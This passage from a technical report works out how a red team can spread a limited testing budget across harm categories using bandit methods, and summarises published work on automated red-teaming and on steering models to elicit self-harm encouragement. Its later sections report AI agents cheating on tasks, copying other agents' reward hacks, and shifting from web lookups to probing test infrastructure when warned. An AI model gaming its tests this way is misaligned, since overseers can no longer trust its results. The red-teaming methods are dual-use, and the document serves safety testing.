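The team learns of a hit only after it happens, so a large batch can exceed a limit on hits. If better probes raise C's hit rate to 0.10, a batch of 200 would produce about 20 hits, double the limit. Smaller batches reduce this risk, but even a single probe can exceed a limit of zero, so a separate budget cannot replace an outright ban on probes that might produce an illegal output.

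### Cheaper judges and harmless substitutes

A cheaper judge lowers f, but its mistakes can cost more than it saves. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) calculates how often to pay for an expert rating, when a cheap judge rates every output, to estimate the average rating as accurately as possible on a given budget.

For hits and misses, the calculation compares the judge's error rate, e, with the variance of the true verdicts, v = θ(1 − θ). If e is greater than about v, the judge does not help, and the expert should rate every output. Otherwise, the best share of outputs to check at random is

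√( (judge's cost / expert's cost) × e / (v − e) ).

The table applies this to a judge that catches every hit, wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs and costs a hundredth as much as an expert.

| Category | Variance v | Judge's error rate e | Share to check at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.090 | 0.009 | 3% |
| B | 0.020 | 0.010 | 10% |
| C | 0.005 | 0.010 | all |
| D | 0.0005 | 0.010 | all |

The judge saves most where the harm is least severe. In D, its error rate would have to fall below about 1 in 2,000 before random checks became worthwhile. Checking only the flagged outputs costs much less, but it misses any hit the judge fails to flag. Angelopoulos and colleagues also propose a policy that checks more often where the judge is likely to be wrong but gives every output some chance of being checked. In one test, it needed about 40% of the budget required for expert ratings alone. The "expert"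 in that test was another AI model, so the saving may not carry over to biologists.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) likewise recommends more human ratings for the kinds of output where the automated judge predicts those ratings poorly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human labels to limit the plausible range of a judge's error rates, then estimates the model's failure rate within those limits. A version that also groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%. For D, however, 1,000 human labels would contain half a hit on average, so they would provide almost no evidence about how many hits the judge catches.

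Too few expert checks also slow down learning. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (2026) analyses a bandit that sees a cheap signal after every choice and can pay for the true outcome only a limited number of times. Its regret bound is the usual one multiplied by about

1 + √(rounds / outcomes bought).

For 10,000 rounds, this factor is 11 with 100 true outcomes and about 4 with 1,000.

A harmless proxy task can help in D by showing which inputs to give a real probe. Suppose a question about related but safe knowledge costs 0.5 units and selects 5% of inputs for a real probe, with f = 9.5 and h = 1,000. If that 5% includes 80% of the inputs that would produce hits, D's ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.58, well above C's. If it includes only 5% of them, the proxy does no better than chance and the ratio falls to 0.05. Using the proxy gives D a higher ratio than direct probing if it catches more than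 about 10% of the hits, and a higher ratio than C's if it catches more than about 28%.

The same proxy is much less useful if f = 2 and h = 16,000. Even when it catches 80% of the hits, the ratio is only 0.11, because h still applies to each hit. If the team instead replaces the real task with the harmless one, h is close to zero, but each hit should get a lower weight because it is weaker evidence. The team still needs some real probes to check how well the two tasks agree.

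### Whether the ratio rule starves the most dangerous category

The main objection to dividing by cost is that the most dangerous categories are often the most expensive to test. In the invented example, D's high cost cancels out its large severity weight. If the team knew all the hit rates and followed the ratio rule, it would spend its whole budget on C and never probe D.

With uncertain hit rates, the result depends on the prior and the cost. If D starts at Beta(1, 1999), the team knows C's ratio, and every probe in D misses, D gets about 270 probes from a budget of 10,000 units, slightly more than the 250 it gets in an equal split. If each probe in D cost 100 units, its first draw would beat C less than once in a billion, so D would almost certainly get no probes. The objection is therefore correct for very expensive categories and for those whose priors are too low.

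*Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (2019) describes the same problem with an upper-confidence-bound rule, which hardly ever returns to arms that have done badly. The paper fixes this by reserving certain rounds for each arm in advance. *Thompson Sampling for Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Sleeping Arms and Long-Term Fairness Constraints* (2020) combines minimum shares with Thompson sampling. In one simulation, the arm with the lowest average reward had a fairly high minimum share. It fell short of that share in the first few rounds but had reached it by the end.

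The team should set D's guaranteed minimum, or coverage floor, as a number of probes rather than a share of the budget, because 5% of the budget would cover only 50 probes. The right number depends on the lowest hit rate the team needs to detect. About 300 probes give a 95% chance of detecting a rate of 1%. In D, they use 3,000 units of the budget and yield 450 fewer points than using those units on C, out of a possible 2,500. Detecting a rate of 0.1% with the same probability would take 3,000 probes and three times the budget.

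A floor that fits the budget therefore protects the team against a large error in its beliefs about D, but at D's true failure rate, the tests it guarantees will probably not find a failure. The floor also provides some of the exploration that the bandit rule would otherwise have to do. Patil and colleagues show that with UCB1 and a long enough campaign, the extra loss compared with the best policy that respects the floors stays below a constant.

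A floor should not override the other limits. After a confirmed hit, the team should suspend D's floor until the developers have made a repair. A category that the team may not legally probe cannot have a floor.

### When a weight or cost is wrong by a factor of ten

Multiplying a category's weight by ten raises its ratio as much as dividing its cost by ten. Either change, made to any one of the four categories, would put it first. Errors in the other direction matter less, because dividing one category's weight by ten moves C out of first place only if that category is C, in which case B comes first.

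The next table compares three ways of spending 10,000 units when D's true weight is uncertain. Each figure is the total the plan would achieve, as a share of the best possible total.

| Plan | D's weight is 200 | D's weight is 2,000 | D's weight is 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on C | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Everything on D | 4% | 40% | 100% |
| 56% on C, 44% on D | 58% | 74% | 58% |

The mixed plan is never the best, but its worst case is better than that of any other division between C and D. It may suit a team whose experts disagree about the weight by a factor of ten in each direction. It still allows only 440 probes in D, which gives about a 20% chance of a hit at the true rate.

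The weight may also need to reflect whether developers can act on a discovery. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the priority of a human review should depend on whether the reviewer can do anything about an error, as well as on the error's likelihood, impact and cost. For a red team, this means multiplying severity by the chance that a hit will lead to a repair. If developers could fix 80% of the failures in C, 20% of those in D and all of those in A and B, C's ratio would fall to 0.20, level with B's, and D's would fall to 0.02, well below A's.

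A team can correct some errors in its cost estimates during a campaign. The first few probes show whether it has misjudged f, and the first hits show whether it has misjudged h, although in D it may never get a hit and so never learn h. Probes cannot show how severe a failure would be, so a team that is unsure of its severity weights has to settle them with people who understand the harm, or spread its budget to allow for disagreement about them.

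## When the list of categories is incomplete

Every rule described so far chooses from a list of categories that the team wrote before testing. Regret compares the team's results with those of the best category on that list, so a team can have no regret and still miss the model's worst behaviour. A list can also be too coarse, when a broad category contains one narrow kind of input on which the model fails very often.

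### Behaviours nobody listed

Suppose the team in the invented example never lists encouragement of disordered eating. Its probes may still bring out the behaviour by accident, for instance when a tester playing someone at risk of self-harm gets advice on extreme fasting. A judge that checks only for encouragement of self-harm (C) might record that output as a miss. To catch such cases, the team can have the judge flag anything else that looks harmful and have a person read a sample of the misses. A Good–Turing estimate based on these flags gives the rough probability that the next probe will reveal another unlisted failure. It covers only failures that the existing probes can trigger and the judge can recognise.

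A broader search needs probes that do not start from the list. Anthropic's Petri, an automated auditor, explores how a model behaves in a given situation and may find behaviours nobody expected. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) suggest using Petri to discover behaviours and then measuring each one with Bloom, a separate tool that must be given a named behaviour. Petri's findings still depend on which situations the team describes to it.

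### A narrow failure inside a broad category

C's hit rate of 0.005, like D's, could be spread evenly over its inputs or come from only a few of them. For example, 1% of the inputs might fail half the time while the others never fail:

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.005.

If the team writes a new input for each probe, the hit rate in C is the same whether failures are spread across the category or concentrated in a narrow group, so the posterior for C can't distinguish the two cases. But a team that knew about the narrow group could get about 10 hits from 20 probes there, while 20 ordinary probes in C have about a 10% chance of producing at least one.

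A rule that counts raw hits would soon shift testing away from C to A (false reassurance), whose hit rate is 0.10, even though inputs in the narrow group fail five times as often as those in A. C's average hit rate can also mislead the team about harm to users. If the narrow group makes up 10% of users' inputs in C, the hit rate in deployment is 5%, ten times what the team measured.

The team can quickly test whether a successful input belongs to the narrow group by sending it again. If every input in C brings out the behaviour once in 200 tries, ten repeats have a 5% chance of producing another hit. If the input belongs to the narrow group, they will almost certainly produce one. Each hit in C has to be handled, so the team should stop after two or three hits. Gupta and colleagues saw this unevenness when they ran each of 50 test scenarios five times, with some scenarios consistently bringing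 out the behaviour and others consistently failing to.

Repeats show that the input matters, but not which of its features matter. The team can compare several hits to find out. Suppose it records 1,000 features of each input, such as language, topic and format, and each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs. Two unrelated hits have about a 10% chance of sharing a feature, and three have about a 0.1% chance of all sharing one. A feature that three hits share is therefore worth testing with new inputs.

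### Searching for the queries that cause failures

Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) automate this kind of comparison in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*. They search for categories of queries a user might send, such as queries in Chinese about family roles, rather than categories of model behaviour. The failures they look for are violations of 12 principles based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, including that the assistant should not be sexist or support illegal activity.

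The researchers collected 1.4 million queries from public datasets, most of them from real chatbot conversations, and had an AI model describe the features of each one. They used the results to train one model that proposes query categories and another that writes queries to fit a category. A scoring model rates how badly each response violates a principle. An optional filter gives the lowest score to any query that asks for bad behaviour too openly.

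One of their search methods uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others.

1. The category generator proposes query categories, and the query generator writes several queries for each.
2. The model under test answers them, and the scoring model rates the answers.
3. Training adjusts the category generator so that it proposes high-scoring categories more often.

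The query generator does not change, which keeps the queries close to what users write.

The other method, query-category iteration, trains nothing during the search.

1. Keep the five highest-scoring responses found so far, together with their queries.
2. Ask a language model to list five features that these queries share. Those features define a new category.
3. Write new queries from random subsets of the features, and some from unrelated categories, then return to step 1.

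Trying subsets helps to separate the features that cause a failure from those that merely accompany it.

Rahn and colleagues looked for failures in seven models. They compared both methods with random sampling, which tries query categories without learning from the results. This comparison covered all 12 principles for Llama-3.1-8B and four principles for three other models. Each search used up to 102,400 queries to the model under test. The table gives the score of the best category found, averaged over three runs.

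| Principle and model | Random sampling | Reinforcement learning | Query-category iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supremacy, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| AI supremacy, GPT-4.1-Mini | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Illegal activity, Llama-3.1-8B | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Illegal activity, GPT-4.1-Mini | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Religious discrimination, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| Religious discrimination, GPT-4.1-Mini | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

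Scores can be compared only within a principle, and they are not hit rates. If one response scores 4 points higher than another, the scoring model gives it about a 98% chance of being the worse of the two. Reinforcement learning and iteration both beat random sampling in every comparison. Reinforcement learning usually ended with the higher score, while iteration improved faster when there were few queries.

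These comparisons did not use the filter, so some of the high scores come from queries that openly ask for bad behaviour. For example, when the principle was that the assistant should not be abusive, the best category from reinforcement learning for GPT-4.1-Mini consisted of instructions to be rude and aggressive.

With the filter on, the searches found failures that few people would think to test for. One query category for Claude 3.5 Haiku consisted of requests in Russian for a set number of disadvantages of Paris, based on tourists' complaints. The model presented migrants as a problem in 29.2% of its responses. The researchers then tried five alternatives for each of the category's four features, changing one feature at a time. Every change lowered the rate, including changing the language or the city. A team testing for racism with a broad mix of queries would probably never send one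 from this category.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4 often reminisced about a childhood in China when asked in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival. Rahn and colleagues suspect that such failures come from training on separate datasets, from which a model can learn accidental links, such as one between a language and a way of answering.

The method finds unexpected inputs, but only for behaviours that the 12 principles cover. At C's rate of 2 units per probe, one search would use 204,800 units, about 20 times the budget in the invented example, so the method suits behaviours where computing is the main cost. The best of thousands of categories probably scored highest partly by luck, so a team should test it on new queries before making it an arm.

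### Eliciting one named behaviour

Bloom needs only a description of one behaviour. An AI model analyses the behaviour, writes scenarios that might bring it out, and plays the user in each. A judge then scores every conversation from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as a hit. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models this way, with three sets of 100 conversations for each behaviour in each model. Scores from their most reliable judge had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations.

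Bloom was tested on models given hidden instructions to behave oddly in ten different ways. It clearly separated the altered model from the original in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the original promoted itself about as often as the altered model. The results depended heavily on which AI model played the user. For one behaviour, the altered model scored only about 1 point above the original when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about 6 points when other models did.

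A set of 100 conversations has a 61% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs at C's rate of 0.005. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) extends Bloom to find such behaviours with fewer samples. Its method, WILT, revises the simulated user's messages after each round based on the scores. It also steers the tested model's replies by favouring words that the model is likely to use both normally and when instructed to show the behaviour. The table shows the results for encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, in 100 scenarios.

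| Method | Average judge score |
|---|---|
| One conversation per scenario | 23.5% |
| Best of eight conversations | 51.0% |
| Revised messages only | 66.2% |
| Steered replies only | 99.5% |
| WILT (both) | 100% |

These percentages are not hit rates either, since an average of 51% could mean that half the conversations got the maximum score or that all of them got about half marks. WILT beat the best of eight ordinary conversations in 30 of the 32 combinations of four models and eight behaviours.

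A stronger search can also change which model looks safer. Qwen3.5-4B scored more than 30 points lower than Llama-3.2-3B on encouragement of self-harm and on dangerous medical advice when tested with ordinary Bloom, but the two were equally unsafe when tested with WILT.

Skapars and Manino also counted how many ordinary replies it took to match the score of one steered reply. The number ranged from 11 to 898 across six combinations of model and behaviour, with a median of 48.5. Average scores predicted this number poorly. In Qwen3.5-4B, steering raised the scores for political bias and encouragement of self-harm by similar amounts, 48 and 44 points, but matching one steered reply took 63 ordinary replies for political bias and 898 for self-harm.

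Steered hits, like hits from an expert's search, should not count towards a category's α. WILT also requires the model's next-word probabilities, which many outside testers cannot see. Like Bloom, WILT relies on an AI model to invent the scenarios, and Skapars and Manino warn that "a scenario or strategy it cannot imagine goes unaudited".

### Making room for new arms

When a search turns up a new category partway through a campaign, adding it with a uniform prior can waste probes. Suppose the rule counts raw hits, the team already knows A's rate of 0.10, and the model never fails in the new category. Thompson sampling still sends the new category about 30 of the next 226 probes. If the team adds another such category about every 200 probes, these categories will take more than a tenth of the budget throughout the campaign.

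*Ballooning Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ghalme, Dhamal et al., 2020) shows that this is a general problem. When arms keep arriving, the regret of existing bandit rules grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even when measured only against the best arm available at the time. No rule can avoid this if the best arm is equally likely to arrive at any moment. If the best arm tends to arrive early, a rule can do better by exploring new arms only during the first part of the campaign. But a red team has a reason to keep looking, because it can use a late discovery in its next campaign.

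A quick screening test can also limit the waste. Zheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Arriving Arms*, first compare new arms with established ones at low precision and discard any whose highest plausible reward is below the lowest plausible reward of the best arm. The remaining arms then go through the full comparison. The analysis assumes that the player knows an upper limit on the number of arrivals, that each arm's reward rate stays fixed, and that arrivals do not depend on the player's choices. A search that builds new categories from earlier hits violates the last assumption. The confidence limits are also wide when hits are rare, so separating A's hit rate from B's (leaked personal data, 0.02) would take more than 3,000 probes in each.

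A simpler plan is to reserve part of the budget. With 1,000 of its 10,000 units, the team could send 100 probes to each of five new categories at 2 units per probe. A category with a hit rate of 5% would almost certainly produce at least one hit. The chance falls to 39% at a hit rate of 0.5%, and to 5% at the rate of D (hazardous biological help). The reserve therefore works for frequent failures, but a new category as severe as D needs its own guaranteed minimum.

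### Splitting and linking arms

Some bandit rules divide a broad arm into narrower ones as results arrive. Bubeck, Munos and colleagues (2010), in *X-Armed Bandits*, arrange all the possible arms in a tree, where each branch splits a region in two. After t plays in total, n of them in a region at depth h, the rule calculates an upper estimate for that region,

average reward + √(2 ln t / n) + ν₁ρ^h,

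and lowers it if both of the region's branches have lower estimates. It then follows the more promising branch at each fork, plays an arm at the end and adds a new division there. Promising regions therefore get finer divisions.

The last term allows for a region's best arm being better than its average. The player must choose ν₁ and ρ, which requires knowing how sharply rewards can change near the best arm. For the narrow group inside C, the allowance at the level of the whole category would have to be at least 0.495, the difference between 0.5 and 0.005. Allowances that large would make almost every region look promising, so the rule would search nearly everywhere. With infinitely many arms and no assumption about how rewards vary, no rule can guarantee that regret will grow more slowly than the number of rounds on every problem.

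The algorithm in *Multi-armed bandits on implicit metric spaces* (Slivkins, 2011) requires only a tree-shaped classification of the arms, not a numerical measure of their similarity. Such a classification is closer to what a red team has, and the algorithm's guarantees are almost as good as when the similarities are known.

Linking arms lets a result in one change the estimates for others. *Thompson Sampling for Bandits with Clustered Arms* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Johansson, 2021) describes a method that gives each group of arms its own Beta distribution. The method draws a value for every group and picks the group with the highest, then chooses an arm within that group the same way. It uses the result to update the distributions for both the group and the arm. This saves effort because the method can rule out a poor group without testing every arm in it.

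The guarantee assumes that every arm in the best group is better than every arm outside it, and a hidden subcategory violates this assumption. If C consists of 100 subcategories and the model fails in only one of them, C as a whole looks worse than A, and the rule will seldom select C. Carlsson and colleagues found that the method still did well in simulations where the assumption was false. But they had grouped the arms by a number that determined each arm's reward rate, whereas a red team groups its categories by topic.

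It is safer to draw a value for each subcategory directly and use the parent category only to set a prior. A new subcategory of C could start at Beta(0.05, 9.95), which has C's mean of 0.005 and counts for about ten probes. Nearly all its draws would be close to zero, so the team should guarantee it about 20 probes. If 10 of them are hits, the mean rises to 0.34. A prior worth 1,000 probes would hide the discovery, because the same hits would raise the mean only to 0.015.

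Links can also keep a growing list manageable. In *Graph Feedback Bandits on Similar Arms* (2025), a new arm needs no separate exploration if its average reward is very close to that of arms the algorithm has already told apart. But it is hard for a red team to know which categories are similar. Requests about the drawbacks of Paris look almost the same as requests about the drawbacks of Rome, but Claude 3.5 Haiku failed less often on those about Rome.

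### More categories than probes

A generator like the one Rahn and colleagues trained can propose far more query categories than a team could test. Carpentier and Valko (2015) study this situation in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*. At each step the player either returns to a known arm or draws a new one at random from a reservoir, and at the end must name the best arm found. How many arms the player should draw depends on how common good ones are. Carpentier and Valko assume that the share of arms within ε of the best possible reward is roughly proportional to ε^β for small ε, so a small β means that good arms are common.

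For β below 2, their algorithm opens a number of arms proportional to n^(β/2), where n is the total number of plays. With 10,000 plays and β = 1, that is on the order of 100 arms. But if only one query category in 1,000 causes serious failures, 100 random categories have less than a 10% chance of including one that does. Opening 1,000 categories raises the chance to 63% but leaves an average of only ten probes for each.

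The model also assumes that the reservoir is fixed and that one arm gives no information about another. Rahn and colleagues gain their advantage by dropping both assumptions. Their random sampling draws from a fixed reservoir, while reinforcement learning changes the reservoir so that bad categories come up more often.

### Whether unusual failures matter

A search that sends 100,000 queries may find failures that no user will ever encounter. Rahn and colleagues try to prevent this by searching for whole categories of queries and by training the query generator on real user queries. Suppose one query in a million falls into the Paris category. A service with a billion queries a day would then produce about 292 of these failures daily. At one query in a trillion, it would produce about one every ten years. The team needs a sample of its own traffic to tell which frequency is closer to the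 real one.

The defence is weaker for reinforcement learning, which sometimes adds ten or more features to a category, so the category matches fewer and fewer real queries. The training data also included only the first message of each conversation, so it provides little evidence about long conversations.

Skapars and Manino answer the objection by checking that the model would plausibly write the steered replies without steering. On average, the unsteered model gave the words in WILT's replies a higher probability than those in the best of eight ordinary conversations (a geometric mean of 40.0% against 27.5%). Ordinary sampling also reached the same scores as steered replies within 898 tries. This is good evidence that the replies are plausible, but not that the scenarios are, and some of them are artificial. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave differently. Bloom does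 not steer the replies, but its scenarios have the same weaknesses.

Bandit rules count hits on whatever probes the team supplies, even when the inputs are implausible. A team can exclude such inputs beforehand or give their hits a lower weight.

The objection matters more for some categories than for others. False reassurance harms people who come across it by chance, so a failure that almost nobody triggers can wait. Someone who wants help with hazardous biology may keep trying unusual inputs until one works, so a failure in D can be worth repairing even if ordinary users would never find it.

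## When the model and its users change

A complete list of categories is of little use if their hit rates are out of date. Hit rates can change when developers replace a model or repair its failures, and when users change what they ask of it. Ordinary Thompson sampling gives a result from the first day of testing as much weight as one from today. Four kinds of change can make old results misleading, and the team learns of them in different ways.

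| Change | How the team learns of it | Which hit rates change |
|---|---|---|
| New model or safeguard | The developer announces it, at least to its own staff | Possibly all of them |
| Repair of a failure found in testing | The team's own hits prompt it | The repaired category, and sometimes its neighbours |
| New mix of users | Someone has to look for it in the traffic | None on the team's existing probes, only the failure rate among users |
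| Attackers who adapt | Someone has to detect it, often late | None until the team's probes copy the new attacks |

### How far rates can move

Models from the same developer can differ greatly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its December 2026 reports, dated six days apart, give rates of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash, from an earlier generation, cheated in 62.8% of tests. These models may not be direct replacements for one another, so the figures do not isolate the effect of an update. Each figure is also an average over 25 scenarios, which can hide large differences between scenarios.

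A hit rate can also change without a new release. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six models to see whether agents copy each other's cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The effect carried over to a new problem with no shared record to copy from, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. A team that tests agents one at a time could therefore have the wrong rate once customers run them in groups.

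Changes among attackers can go unannounced for weeks. In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but no comparable rise in cyberattacks had appeared (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Experts still saw no such rise in early November (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

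The NCSC was describing attacks that used AI against organisations, not attempts to make a model misbehave. Some of the attackers used open models, which a developer's red team cannot control. Others bought access from illegal resellers, and their requests may reach the developer's own model. The NCSC also said that "different tools come and go", so probes that copy this autumn's attacks will soon be out of date.

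### Why ordinary Thompson sampling reacts slowly

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, studied arms whose reward rates stay constant for a while and then change suddenly, at times the player does not know. They measured regret against the best arm at each moment. Their main negative result compares a world where nothing changes with one where an inferior arm becomes the best for a limited period. If a rule's regret over T rounds is R in the unchanging world, then, under mild conditions, its average regret in the changing world is at least

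C × T / R,

where C depends on the reward rates. A rule whose regret grows like ln T in a fixed world must therefore lose at least on the order of T/ln T when the best arm can change, which is almost proportional to the number of rounds. Ordinary Thompson sampling and UCB1 are both rules of this kind. No rule can keep its regret below the order of √T in both worlds.

A rule with logarithmic regret rarely returns to an arm that has done badly. Suppose a team that counts raw hits has sent 10,000 probes, 65 of them to D (hazardous biological help) without a hit. If the team knows that A (false reassurance) has a hit rate of 0.10, the chance that D's next draw exceeds that rate is 0.9^66, or about 0.1%. An update then raises D's hit rate to 0.20. On average, the rule will send about 1,000 more probes before it tries D again, and will find about 100 fewer hits than if it had sent them to D. When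 it does try D, that probe has an 80% chance of missing.

Rules can also be slow to leave an arm that has got worse. In a simulation by Garivier and Moulines, one of three arms gave a reward 40% of the time, then 90% for 2,000 rounds, then 40% again. UCB1 detected the improvement quickly because it had rarely tried that arm, so its margin of error was still wide. After the arm got worse, UCB1 took a very long time to return to the best arm, which gave a reward 50% of the time. A red team faces the same delay in moving effort away from a behaviour that has been repaired.

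### Forgetting old results

One remedy is to give old results less weight. In *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, Raj and Kalyani (2017) call their version discounted Thompson sampling. For each category, the team keeps a count of hits, H, and misses, M, separate from the prior's α₀ and β₀. After each probe, the team does the following.

1. Multiply H and M in every category by λ, a number slightly below 1.
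2. Add 1 to H or M in the category just probed.
3. Draw the next set of values from Beta(α₀ + H, β₀ + M).

With a discount of λ, a result from k probes ago counts λ^k as much as a new one. The weights add up to at most 1/(1 − λ), so a discount of 0.99 gives an effective memory of about 100 probes. With λ = 1, the rule is ordinary Thompson sampling.

The discount applies to every category, including those the team did not probe. An earlier rule discounted only the arm just played, which suits arms that change only when played. But a new release can change a category that nobody is testing. If another category gets worse while the current favourite stays the same, the favourite's results will not lead to more probes of other categories.

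Discounting widens an unplayed arm's posterior and leaves its mean almost unchanged, as Raj and Kalyani point out, but only while the record outweighs the prior. Suppose D has 300 clean probes and a uniform prior, and the team then sends 500 probes elsewhere with λ = 0.99. D's record shrinks to the equivalent of about two clean probes, and its posterior mean rises from 0.003 to 0.25. If the team knows A's rate and counts raw hits, D will get about a sixth of all probes in the long run, far more than under the ordinary rule.

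A sceptical prior such as Beta(1, 1999) prevents this, but if the rule counts raw hits, it would then almost never choose D, however much D's true rate had risen. With discounting, the prior's influence never fades, so a badly chosen prior keeps distorting how effort is divided.

Sliding-window Thompson sampling uses only the last τ probes, counted across all categories, and ignores everything earlier. Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings*, analysed a version with Beta posteriors and uniform priors, correcting errors in an earlier proof. They show that the number of times the rule plays any one arm when it is not the best is at most on the order of

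U + T ln τ / (Δ²τ).

U is the number of rounds in which the window may contain misleading results, because another arm's highest rate within the window was at least as high as the lowest rate of the arm that is now best. Δ is the smallest gap between the best arm and the rest in the remaining rounds. A longer window increases U after each change, while a shorter one leaves too few results to tell the arms apart.

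Measured by raw hits, the gap between A and B (leaked personal data) is 0.08. With that gap, the second term exceeds T for any window shorter than about 1,100 probes, even without the unknown constants, so the bound guarantees nothing for those windows.

Several papers give formulas for how many past rounds to remember. For one change in 10,000 rounds, the formulas of Garivier and Moulines give a window of about 600 rounds, or a discount with an effective memory of about 400. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Qi, Wang and Zhu, 2023) gives a memory of only about 70. With these settings, regret grows no faster than the square root of the product of the number of rounds and the number of changes, apart from logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible rate.

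The recommendations differ so much because they concern how regret grows over long runs and do not determine the best setting for a particular campaign. Qi and colleagues' proof also uses normal draws instead of Beta draws, and one of its constants is about 72 billion. Raj and Kalyani prove no regret bound for their Beta version.

### Forgetting when hits are rare

A memory that suits a frequent failure is far too short for a rare one. The table shows how many hits to expect in 100 probes of each category, and how many probes the team would have to remember to expect ten hits.

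| Category | Expected hits in 100 probes | Probes for 10 expected hits | Matching discount | Cost of those probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: false reassurance | 10 | 100 | 0.99 | 100 |
| B: leaked personal data | 2 | 500 | 0.998 | 500 |
| C: encouragement of self-harm | 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.9995 | 4,000 |
| D: hazardous biological help | 0.05 | 20,000 | 0.99995 | 200,000 |

These are probes within one category. If λ is 0.99 for all probes together and D gets 5% of them, D's record carries the weight of only about five probes. Even with a clean record, the upper bound on D's hit rate would then be very high, and the team would be discarding evidence that took 10 units per probe to collect.

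The team would need 20 times the budget of the invented example to fill a memory of 20,000 probes in D, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. The team can gradually discount A's past results each time it probes A. In D, it should keep every result from the current release at full weight and discard results only when something about the system changes. C falls in between, and a discount there is reasonable only if the team probes it thousands of times per release.

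This mixed scheme is a suggestion based on the hit rates. All the guarantees above assume the same discount or window for every arm, and no trial that varied the speed of forgetting by behaviour category had been found by December 2026.

### Resetting at a release

When the team knows the date of a change, it can discount the old record once, on that date, instead of gradually. It multiplies each category's H and M by a number ρ between 0 and 1, adds the prior back, and continues as usual. Setting ρ to 0 discards the old record completely.

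Suppose one category is cheating by agents, and the team recorded 628 hits in 1,000 probes of an old model. The new model cheats 8% of the time, and 100 new probes produce eight hits. A uniform prior gives the following estimates.

| Old record kept | Estimated hit rate of the new model |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 probes | 0.58 |
| The equivalent of 10 probes (ρ = 0.01) | 0.14 |
| Nothing | 0.09 |

The team can use past releases to decide how much to keep. If a category's hit rates across releases have mean p and standard deviation s, a Beta distribution with the same mean and spread counts for

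p(1 − p)/s² − 1

probes. For the three Gemini models above, this comes to about 1.5 probes, so a long record on one of them would be almost worthless for predicting another. These three examples exaggerate the spread, because they include an unusually high rate. A team should use every release it has tested, and it can keep more of the record after a minor patch than after a new model.

The severity weights may need revising at the same time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK's AI Security Institute warns that cheating could do more harm as models become more capable, even if it becomes no more common. A category could then deserve more probes even though its hit rate has not changed.

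In D, a reset also restarts the guaranteed minimum. At 300 probes per release, three releases in one campaign would take 9,000 of the team's 10,000 units. A developer's own team can first run a check that takes less effort, computing the probability of a chosen harmful sentence on the same stored inputs before and after the update. A large rise would be a strong reason to discard the old clean results. A small change would be a weaker reason to keep them, because the model could have become more likely to give the same information in other words.

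### Repairs change what the team is measuring

The red team helps bring about repairs, so the more efficiently Thompson sampling finds failures, the sooner its record goes out of date. Suppose behaviour A has 250 hits in 2,500 probes, and a repair then cuts its hit rate from 0.10 to 0.01. If the team keeps the full record and counts raw hits, A needs about 20,000 more probes before its estimated rate falls below B's rate of 0.02. Scaling the old record down to the equivalent of 100 probes reduces that number to about 800, and scaling it down to 10 reduces it to about 80.

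The team should test the repair with new inputs and check related categories. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested whether instructions could stop 22 models from cheating on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions listed the prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test infrastructure. In four models, the instructions increased cheating.

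If those two forms of cheating were separate arms, a team that reset only web search would have kept an outdated record for the form that was becoming more common. After a repair, a team is safer resetting the repaired category almost completely and weakening the records of neighbouring categories. The Kouremetis experiment changed only the prompt, so retraining a model might have different side effects.

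### Detecting changes that nobody announces

Some bandit rules reset an arm's record when they detect a change in its hit rate. A common detector, CUSUM, keeps a running score that compares an old hit rate, θ₀, with a possible new one, θ₁. A hit adds ln(θ₁/θ₀) to the score, and a miss adds ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)), which is negative if θ₁ is the higher rate. The score never goes below zero, and the detector signals a change when the score passes a threshold.

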